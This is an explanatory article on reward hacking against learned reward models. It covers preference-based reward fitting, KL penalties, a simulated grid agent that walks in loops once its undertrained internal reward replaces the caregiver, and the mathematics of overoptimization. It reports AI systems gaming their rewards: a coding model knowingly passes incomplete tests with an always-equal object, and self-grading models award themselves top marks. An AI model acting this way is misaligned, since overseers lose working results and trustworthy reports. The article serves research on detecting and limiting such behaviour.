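# Reward hacking against a learned internal reward: why undertrained reward models are exploited and how to detect it

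## What a learned internal reward is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score often comes from a second model that has learned to imitate a judge. If the imitation is poor, training can raise the score while the program's work gets worse. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes a simulated agent that learned to walk to a green square on a small grid while a caregiver program rewarded each arrival. Afterwards, the agent could learn only from its own model of the caregiver's rewards. When that model had been trained on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward went up, but it reached the square less often and began walking in loops.

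The policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. With language models, the policy is the model that writes the responses. An episode is one run of the task, such as twenty moves on the grid or one answer to one prompt. During an episode, the agent receives numbers called rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by higher reward more probable. This procedure doesn't refer to the task itself, so it would optimize rewards from a broken sensor in the same way.

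A learned internal reward is a trained model, or a signal computed from the agent itself, that supplies reward in place of an overseer. A video game's rules produce a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A person can recognise a good result but would struggle to write a formula for it in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A person also can't score every action, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and trained a model to supply the reward for all of them. On their Atari games, 5,000 judgements took roughly five hours of human labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage,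 compared with about $25 for computing. In other cases, a learned reward is needed because the overseer is slow or has left, like the caregiver on the grid.

### Where the learned reward comes from

The most direct way to build a learned internal reward is to train a neural network to predict an overseer's numerical scores. The developer stores each situation and action with the score the overseer gave it, then fits the network by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded scores. If the network predicts 0.1 where the overseer gave 0.4, the squared error is 0.09. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built their agent's internal reward this way.

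People are not very consistent at giving absolute scores, though, and Christiano and colleagues found them much better at comparisons. Their raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B is

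$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that judges will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all recorded comparisons. If judges chose A in three comparisons out of four, the penalty is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents an equivalent version in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and A wins with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$; setting $p = e^r$ recovers the formula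 above. Its title, shortened to RLHF, is also the usual name for training a language model against a reward model fitted to human judgements.

Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Only the gap matters in both cases, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that one should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and should not treat the raw score as a measure of worth. The formula also handles careless raters poorly, because it treats a mistake as extremely unlikely when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10%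 of the time.

A language model can also produce the reward by assessing its own answers, with no separate reward network. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action, and a function converts the assessment into a number that supplements the reward from the environment. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses the simplest version, in which the model grades its own answer between 0 and 1 and the grade is the reward. The model then earns more by always writing 1 than by grading honestly, regardless of how good its answers are.

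### Intended, proxy and gold reward

The intended reward is the score the overseer would give if present and fully informed. Developers want training to raise it but can rarely observe it. The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, when that differs from the intended reward. A learned internal reward is nearly always a proxy, as is a hand-written test suite.

To test whether training against a proxy has moved a policy away from the intended behavior, experimenters evaluate the policy with a gold reward, a trusted stand-in for the intended reward that is not used to train the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues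 (2026) used a panel of three leading language models, which they called a stronger reference, not ground truth. The same caution applies to any gold reward that is itself a model, because the evaluation can't reveal a flaw that the gold reward shares with the proxy.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) counts a response as a hack if its proxy reward is at or above one threshold and its gold reward is at or below another. In the paper's programming tasks, the proxy was an incomplete set of automatic tests. One hack passed the tests without sorting the list it was supposed to sort, by returning an object that the programming language treats as equal to anything.

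Overoptimization, by contrast, is the stage of training in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the pass rate on the proxy tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then dropped to 0.12. People wrote those tests, so the run illustrates the definition but provides little evidence about learned rewards. A policy can hack on some prompts well before this stage, as long as real improvement on the others keeps the average gold reward rising.

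Researchers often measure how far optimization has gone by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the trained policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi_0$ from which training started:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over possible responses $y$. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It would be zero if the policy had not changed. Best-of-$n$ sampling optimizes without further training by generating $n$ responses from the policy and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Its divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 0.19 for two samples and about 5.9 for a thousand. In RLHF, the objective usually includes the divergence as well. The policy maximises its proxy reward minus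 $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting policy.

KL divergence is a rough measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimization, so it can't be used to rank the two methods against each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), adds that KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. A policy that has learned to flatter may therefore have only a small KL divergence from the original policy.

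### When a reward can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, based on how two reward functions rank policies. $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under one reward function, with later rewards counting for less, and $J_2(\pi)$ is the same total under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the first total and lowers the second. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner gets 1 instead of 2. A proxy that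 assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is not hackable here, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the policy set includes all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one rates all policies the same. A model fitted to a finite number of judgements will almost never match the intended ranking exactly, so they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They add that a hackable reward may not be hacked in practice, because training may never reach the policies that make it hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some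 reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer worries about, but both definitions only classify a proxy as hackable or not, and neither takes into account how much data the reward model was trained on.

### Undertrained and misspecified rewards

An undertrained reward has errors that come from too little data or training and would shrink with more. The agent on the grid is a clear example, because with the full data, the same kind of network kept it reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

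A misspecified reward has errors that more data of the same kind would not fix. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical and scientific questions using a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. A single language model checked each response against the list, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged to be met. A weak checker agreed with the reference panel on 76% to 83% of criteria, and a strong one on 92%. Even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges who did not use it preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. The evidence for the cause is correlational, but the rubrics most likely omitted important failings, so no checker could penalize them.

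The remedy for an undertrained reward is more data, while a misspecified one requires asking the overseer a different question. Some failures are harder to classify. Christiano and colleagues trained one reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. It seems better to call this reward undertrained in the situations the policy later reached, because the overseer's question was fine and Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns. The reward can still look misspecified, since more comparisons of beginners' play would probably not have helped much. "Misspecification" is also often used more broadly. Wang and colleagues apply it to any proxy that fails to preserve the intended ordering of outputs, which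 would include undertrained rewards.

### Two meanings of "internalization"

According to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, a learner internalizes the values of its caregiver (the overseer) when its reward model reproduces the caregiver's rewards. Internalization is incomplete if the model reproduces them only partly.

Beigi and colleagues use the word for a process inside the policy. They measured whether a model under training could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, predict what the proxy tests would accept, and identify what the tests failed to check. Early in training, the model actually sorted the list. By step 140, it wrote in its reasoning that the always-equal object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. Mahmoud and colleagues also apply the word to the policy. Their "self-internalization gap" compares how probable a response is under the policy with and without the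 rubric in its prompt. The gap narrows as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it.

The distinction matters because the two can have opposite effects on reward hacking. A reward model that copies its overseer more faithfully leaves less to exploit. A policy that better understands what its evaluator accepts can better exploit what remains, although Beigi and colleagues note that it can also use this knowledge honestly. From here on, "internalization" means how faithfully the learned internal reward reproduces the intended reward in the situations the agent will meet. The other phenomenon, a policy coming to represent what its evaluator accepts, is always described in full.

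## A simulated learner that replaces its caregiver's reward with its own

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built their simulation to study why much of the behaviour that parents shape in a child with praise and disapproval continues when no parent is in the room. Learning from reward alone doesn't predict this. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews evidence that a signal an animal has learned to value stops motivating the animal after appearing enough times without food or another innate reward, while people largely keep the ethical values they acquire when young. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner proposed that children learn a model of their caregiver's rewards and use it to reward themselves. Their simulation compares agents with and without such a model.

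### The grid and the caregiver

The world is a five-by-five grid with a green goal square and three obstacles. At the start of each episode, the computer places the goal, the obstacles and the agent at random. The agent has 20 steps, and at each one it can turn 90 degrees or move forward one square. Moving forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and turning carries none. When the agent reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the computer draws a new layout, so the agent can reach the goal more than once in an episode.

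The caregiver is the only source of positive reward. Without the caregiver, the highest total reward an agent can get is zero, which it gets by never moving forward.

The agent maximises a sum that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call its utility:

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

$R_e$ is the reward from the environment, here only the penalty for moving. $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $R_i$ is the output of the learned internal reward model. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With the caregiver present, a step onto the green square gives a reward of $0.4 - 0.045 = 0.355$. After the caregiver leaves, the same step gives $R_i - 0.045$. If $R_i$ is 0.4, the policy receives the same reward as before.

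The policy and the reward model are separate neural networks with the same architecture. The policy learns by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its value. The reward model takes the current state and action and predicts only the reward the caregiver would give for that step.

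The reward network learns from the rewards that the agent stores while the caregiver is present. Most of these are zero, because most steps don't end on the green square. A network could therefore reach a low average error by predicting a reward near zero everywhere. To prevent this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced each training batch by reward size, so that arrivals at the goal were no longer rare in it.

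### What the agent kept after the caregiver left

The main experiment ran for 12,000 episodes, and some agents lost their caregiver after the first 6,000. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner averaged the results over ten runs with different random starting conditions. Agents whose caregiver stayed throughout improved until their performance was close to the best possible. Agents that lost the caregiver and had no internal reward soon stopped reaching the goal, as expected given the costs. Agents that lost the caregiver but had an internal reward kept reaching the goal as often as those whose caregiver stayed.

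Rong and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that, in this setting, the model had fully internalized the caregiver's rewards. The evidence is strongest for the situations a competent agent encounters. An agent that already walks to the goal rarely visits unusual parts of the grid, so errors in the learned reward there could go unnoticed as long as the policy has no incentive to visit them.

A second experiment tested the agent in new situations. It learned with the caregiver in grids with one obstacle, then trained for 6,000 episodes in grids with five obstacles, using only its internal reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored it by the reward the caregiver would have given over 100 held-out episodes, so the caregiver's reward is the gold reward here. They compared it with a frozen agent, which stopped learning when the caregiver left, and an "oracle" agent, which trained on the caregiver's real reward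 in the new grids. The agent with an internal reward did significantly better than the frozen one. Its difference from the oracle was not significant ($p = 0.32$), although with ten seeds a modest shortfall could easily go undetected. Tests on a few hand-picked layouts gave much the same pattern, except in one layout where all three agents performed at ceiling.

Extra obstacles change the route to the green square but not what the caregiver rewards. The policy has to plan a new sequence of moves, while the reward network only has to detect that the next step lands on the goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expected this kind of advantage because predicting the reward for a single action doesn't require looking ahead. The test favours the reward network, though, and would be harder if the new environment changed which outcomes deserve reward.

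In the final experiment, the learning agent had to help another player reach its goal. This green player, controlled by a fixed program, walks to the green square if it can find a path and otherwise stands still. A boulder blocks its path in every grid. The agent can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere, and the caregiver rewards it only when the green player arrives. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, agents without an internal reward stopped helping, while agents with one continued to move boulders out of the way in new grids. Success was much rarer than in the basic task, since the plotted scale for goals reached ends at 0.37 instead of 2.

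Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a caregiver who gives the reward as soon as the agent has moved the boulder, which might seem more natural. They expect the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, unless it could infer what the caregiver was praising it for. They didn't run this version, which would be an example of a misspecified reward.

### Training the reward model on a twelfth of the data

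Six thousand episodes of 20 steps give 120,000 rewards, the largest amount on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's plot of the network's error. By that count, the undertrained network learned from about 10,000 rewards, or 500 episodes' worth.

The agent overoptimized its internal reward, which rose while the agent reached the goal less often. The agent could already do the task when the caregiver left, so the decline came from further training on the internal reward rather than from a lack of skill.

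The plot shows internal reward on a scale from 0.4 to 0.6 and goals reached on a scale from 1 down to 0.75, which suggests that the agent lost at most about a quarter of its arrivals over the period shown. An agent with no internal reward lost all of them. Even this poorly trained reward therefore preserved most of the behaviour, and someone who saw only the agent's successes could have missed the problem.

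Rong and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the agent's loops, which never reached the green square, to inconsistent scores from the reward model. A correct model gives every such loop a total of zero or less, because it rewards only reaching the square and penalizes forward steps. If the model has errors, the scores around a loop can add up to a positive total, which the agent can collect again on every lap. By this stage the caregiver has gone and no new rewards enter the store, so nothing in the simulation would correct the model.

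### How a small error can pay better than the goal

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from the study. Suppose that an honest route to the green square takes four forward steps and two free turns. The agent earns

$$\frac{0.4 - 4 \times 0.045}{6} = \frac{0.22}{6} \approx 0.037$$

per step, and then starts again on a new grid. Now suppose that, on one square, the reward network wrongly gives 0.04 for turning left when the agent faces north, and 0.04 for turning right when it faces west. The agent can turn left and right on that square for the rest of the episode and earn 0.04 at every step. Over 20 steps this comes to 0.80, against about 0.73 for walking honest routes at the same rate throughout. The caregiver would have given nothing for it.

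These errors would hardly affect the network's average accuracy. A grid with three obstacles has 21 squares on which the agent can stand, apart from the goal. With four directions to face and three possible actions, that makes 252 combinations of state and action, and the example needs errors in only two of them. If one combination in a hundred carries an error of 0.04 and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error rises by

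$$0.01 \times 0.04^2 = 0.000016.$$

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner plot errors for their reward network that range from around 0.00001 to around 0.001. An increase of 0.000016 would be visible near the bottom of that range but not near the top.

The average error can also leave out the situations that matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a different simulation, in which a network that judged actions had an error of one in a million when weighted by the behaviour it had seen, but 13% to 27% over all combinations of situation and action. A loop that a competent agent never walked while the caregiver was present would add almost nothing to the weighted average.

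Loops that include forward moves need larger errors, because the extra reward has to offset the penalty for moving. Circling a block of four squares takes four forward steps and four turns, which carry a total penalty of 0.18. To beat the intended route in the example, the network would have to give an average reward of about 0.06 per step around the loop. An agent will find such a loop only if it tries the moves involved. The next section explains why training tends to find errors of this kind.

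### How large the errors may have been

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner don't report which states the undertrained network scored wrongly, or by how much. Two features of their method might explain the errors, but they didn't test either explanation.

One is the balancing of the training batches. A network that had to give the same prediction for every input would minimise its squared error by predicting the average reward in its batches. That average is 0.2 if half the examples are zeros and half are 0.4, but only 0.04 in unbalanced data from an agent that reaches the goal twice in 20 steps. This matters because networks often predict values closer to this constant when an input is unlike their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern on eight datasets of images and text. It found that unfamiliar inputs produce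 weaker signals inside the network, so the network's fixed terms determine most of the output.

If the same thing happened on the grid, the reward network would score unfamiliar states near 0.2. A free turn in such a state would then yield more than five times as much reward per step as the honest route in the example. Even a forward step would net 0.155, so an agent that kept to unfamiliar states could collect a lot of reward without going near the goal.

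The effect may not have been so strong. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with far more dimensions than a small grid, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. The reward network also worked with five obstacles after training on one, so a new layout alone wasn't enough to make a well-trained model fail. An undertrained model, however, has been trained on fewer layouts, so more of the grid would be unfamiliar to it. Retraining it without balanced batches, or listing its scores for moves that don't reach the goal, would show whether the balancing contributed to the loops.

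The other feature is the relation between data and error. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that each doubling of the number of rewards cut the network's squared error on test data tenfold. They call this relation exponential, but a constant factor per doubling is a power law, in which the error is proportional to $n^{-3.3}$ for $n$ rewards. Going from the full data to a twelfth of it undoes about 3.6 doublings, so the error should grow by a factor of

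$$10^{\log_2 12} \approx 3{,}800.$$

This is probably too high. The errors in their plot vary by roughly a factor of a hundred across a range of data that should include the undertrained case. The stated relation may describe only part of the curve.

A hundredfold difference in mean squared error would be enough to explain the failure. A mean squared error of 0.00001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.003 per prediction, less than a tenth of what the honest route in the example earns per step. At a mean squared error of 0.001, the typical error is about 0.03, nearly as much as the honest route earns. With errors of that size spread over hundreds of combinations, some loop would very likely earn more reward than walking to the goal from at least some starting positions.

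### When a learner is ready to be left alone

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner describe the failure as the result of optimising an internalized reward prematurely. This raises the question of when it is safe for the caregiver to leave, and they answer it with a rule from economics. Let $n$ be the amount of feedback the reward model has learned from, $B(n)$ the benefit of having a model trained on that much feedback, and $C(n)$ the cost of providing it. The cost includes the caregiver's effort and the delay before the learner becomes productive on its own. The learner is ready for independence when

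$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial n} < \frac{\partial C}{\partial n},$$

that is, when a little more feedback would cost more than the improvement in the internal reward is worth.

The downside is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit depends on what the learner will do later. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that a learner can only weakly estimate this benefit, because its future is uncertain. They suggest that cultural evolution could estimate it on average, over many learners. A developer could imitate this by training several agents with different amounts of feedback, removing the overseer from each and comparing how they perform. The result would only hold for later conditions similar to those in the trial.

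The benefit also doesn't have to be proportional to the drop in the reward model's average error. In the illustration, reducing a typical error from 0.03 to 0.01 could remove nearly every loop that gives more reward than the goal, while a further reduction to 0.003 might barely change the agent's behaviour. Reducing the error would then stop being useful once the remaining errors were too small to make a loop more rewarding than the goal. That point would move if the agent trained for much longer or entered a larger world, because it would have more chances to find a loop that still gives more reward.

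Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer the rule as a way of thinking about development and don't estimate either side of it. They couldn't have estimated the benefit's slope from their data, because they compare behaviour at only two amounts of training, the full set and a twelfth of it. Half the data might have been enough, or the fully trained model might have failed after a much longer period alone. The setting was also unusually simple. The caregiver gave one of two values, never made a mistake and rewarded an outcome that was visible on a grid of 25 squares. People judging a language model's answers are much less consistent, and the answers vary far more.

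The rule also provides no way to tell if the caregiver has left too early. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner could see the failure because they kept counting arrivals at the green square, but they propose no way for the agent to detect it without that count. The agent's only remaining measure of success was its internal reward, which was rising.

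## Why optimisation finds the errors in a reward learned from little data

A behaviour can score highly under a learned reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. The more behaviours it tries, the more of both kinds it finds. How much of the resulting score reflects good behaviour depends on the size, shape and location of the reward model's errors.

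### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. Each response has a true value $V$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its proxy score is $U = V + X$, where the error $X$ is independent of $V$ and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. An undertrained reward model would have a larger $s$ than a well-trained one.

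The proxy scores have variance $1+s^2$. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages $3.24\sqrt{1+s^2}$. To find the winner's true value, consider all the responses that would get some score $u$. Among them, the density of true value $v$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which is a normal curve centred on $u/(1+s^2)$. On average, then, the winner's true value is its score divided by $1+s^2$, or $3.24/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

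With $s = 0.5$, the winning response scores 3.62 and has a true value of 2.90. With $s = 2$, it scores 7.25 and has a true value of 1.45. A perfect reward model would have found a response worth 3.24, so the undertrained model with $s = 2$ reports more than twice that value while finding a response worth less than half of it.

This happens even when no individual estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in business decisions, where an executive who picks the project with the highest estimated value will usually be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about their result, quotes a textbook example in which every option is worth zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty is about 2.

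More selection widens the gap between score and value, but the value keeps rising:

| Responses compared | Proxy score, $s=0.5$ | True value, $s=0.5$ | Proxy score, $s=2$ | True value, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

The true value can't fall in this model, because it is a fixed fraction of a score that keeps rising. Gao and colleagues derived the same fraction and called the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The gold reward eventually fell in their experiments, so they concluded that independent noise of this kind couldn't fully explain the results.

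### How the true value can fall

Suppose instead that the reward model is exactly right about most responses but adds 10 to the score of a random one in every thousand, whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of 10 responses then has an average true quality of 1.52, and the highest-scoring of 100 averages 2.27. With 1,000 responses the average falls to 1.37, because 63% of such batches contain at least one overrated response and an overrated response nearly always scores highest. With 3,000 it falls to 0.89. This decline is overoptimization, because the proxy score rises throughout.

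The decline reverses in larger batches. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten overrated responses, and the reward model picks the best of them, which brings the value back up to 1.50. If errors have a maximum size, then with enough selection all the leading candidates have that maximum error, and their ranking depends on quality again. This doesn't happen if there is always a larger error to find.

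*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) made this precise for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-cx}$. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score nearly always comes from a huge error, and the response's true value could be anything. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under slightly stricter conditions and with errors independent of true value, the average true value of responses scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all responses as the threshold rises. If the error's tails instead shrink faster than any exponential, as they do for the normal errors in the table, and true value has no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

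Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a policy away from a reward model's errors. This can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, because very large errors are then common enough that a policy can produce them slightly more often with little increase in KL divergence. Suppose a policy raises to 1% the share of its responses with an error above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward. If the starting probability of an error above $x$ was $e^{-x}$, a light tail, the change requires a KL divergence of about 9.9. If it was $x^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the change requires only about 0.15. With a higher threshold, a smaller share of responses gives the same gain, and the KL divergence needed in the heavy-tailed case falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy always achieves arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily low KL divergence.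 They also point out that training need not find such a policy, and that a bounded reward would rule it out. Bounding the reward has a drawback if large values are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a small chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35. They could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so heavy tails remain possible.

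Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors and quality are related. If the responses that a reward model overrates also tend to be bad, selecting for error lowers the true value instead of just diluting it. Gao and colleagues describe how this could happen with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the length at which more text helps.

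### Where the training data runs out

The answers in that example go wrong outside the range of the training data, where an undertrained reward model can be most wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking usually happens this way: strong optimization moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those outputs.

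Optimization favors unfamiliar outputs even when they are, on average, no better or worse than familiar ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 responses resemble the training data and have errors with $s = 0.5$, while the other 100 don't and have errors with $s = 2$. The best score averages 3.59 among the familiar responses and 5.61 among the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar response therefore scores highest almost every time, and its true value averages about 1.12. If the policy had written only the 900 familiar responses, the true value of the highest-scoring one would have averaged 2.87.

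The true value can therefore fall even when the errors are normally distributed, independent of quality and zero on average, as long as they are larger for some responses than for others and the policy can produce the responses with larger errors. In practice the fall would probably be steeper, because outputs unlike anything in the training data are often rare because they are bad. More data makes the errors on familiar responses smaller and leaves fewer responses unfamiliar.

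### A ceiling set by the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a given amount of comparison data can buy. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Their other symbols are:

- $M$, the number of pairwise comparisons in the training data;
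- $p$, the probability that any given response is a suitable answer to the current prompt, which determines how much the data from one prompt helps with another;
- $K$, the KL budget, a limit on the average KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards;
- $\Delta$, the gain, which is the average gold reward of the chosen response minus $\mu$.

They proved that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

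The limit applies no matter how the developer uses the data, and whether the judges are perfect or make random mistakes as described by the Bradley–Terry model. The proof handles the two terms in the minimum separately.

For $K$, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality that limits how far a change of policy can raise an average for a given KL divergence. For any positive number $t$, it gives

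$$t\Delta \le K + \ln \mathbb{E}_0\!\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the gold reward of the chosen response and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the base policy. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so $R$ is simply normal there and the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

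For $M$, they count the responses that the data can say anything about. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ suit the current prompt. Any other response has an expected reward of $\mu$ given the data, so choosing it produces no gain on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest amount by which any of the compared and suitable responses beats $\mu$, with $Z=0$ if none of them does. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses,

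$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ leads to the same expression as before, with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$. Then $\ln(1+2pM) = \ln 201 \approx 5.3$, and the gain can't exceed about $3.26\sigma$. Best-of-$n$ sampling reaches a KL divergence of 5.3 at around 540 samples. Beyond that, the amount of data sets the ceiling, and further optimization can't raise it. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and proxies that come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when both $K$ and $M$ are large, so the ceiling is fairly tight. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

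A logarithm grows slowly, and its square root grows even more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from 2.53 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The next section covers experiments by Aouad and colleagues that tested this dependence in language models.

### Scarcity and overconfidence

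The ceiling limits the gain but doesn't imply a loss. In the second half of the proof, a response that appears in no comparison is worth $\mu$ on average, so a policy that picks it does as well on average as the base policy. A shortage of data therefore can't by itself explain why an agent that could already do its task would get worse.

Another step in the same paper shows what else is needed. To prove that the ceiling is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a particular proxy, the expected gold reward of each response given the data:

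$$\hat r(i) = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T],$$

where $T$ is the record of comparisons. They show that if a policy chooses a response $J$ using only the data, the prompt and chance, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_J] = \mathbb{E}[\hat r(J)].$$

Once the data is fixed, the policy's choice gives no further information about the rewards. The expected reward of whichever response it chooses therefore equals the value $\hat r$ gives that response, and the two remain equal when averaged over all possible datasets.

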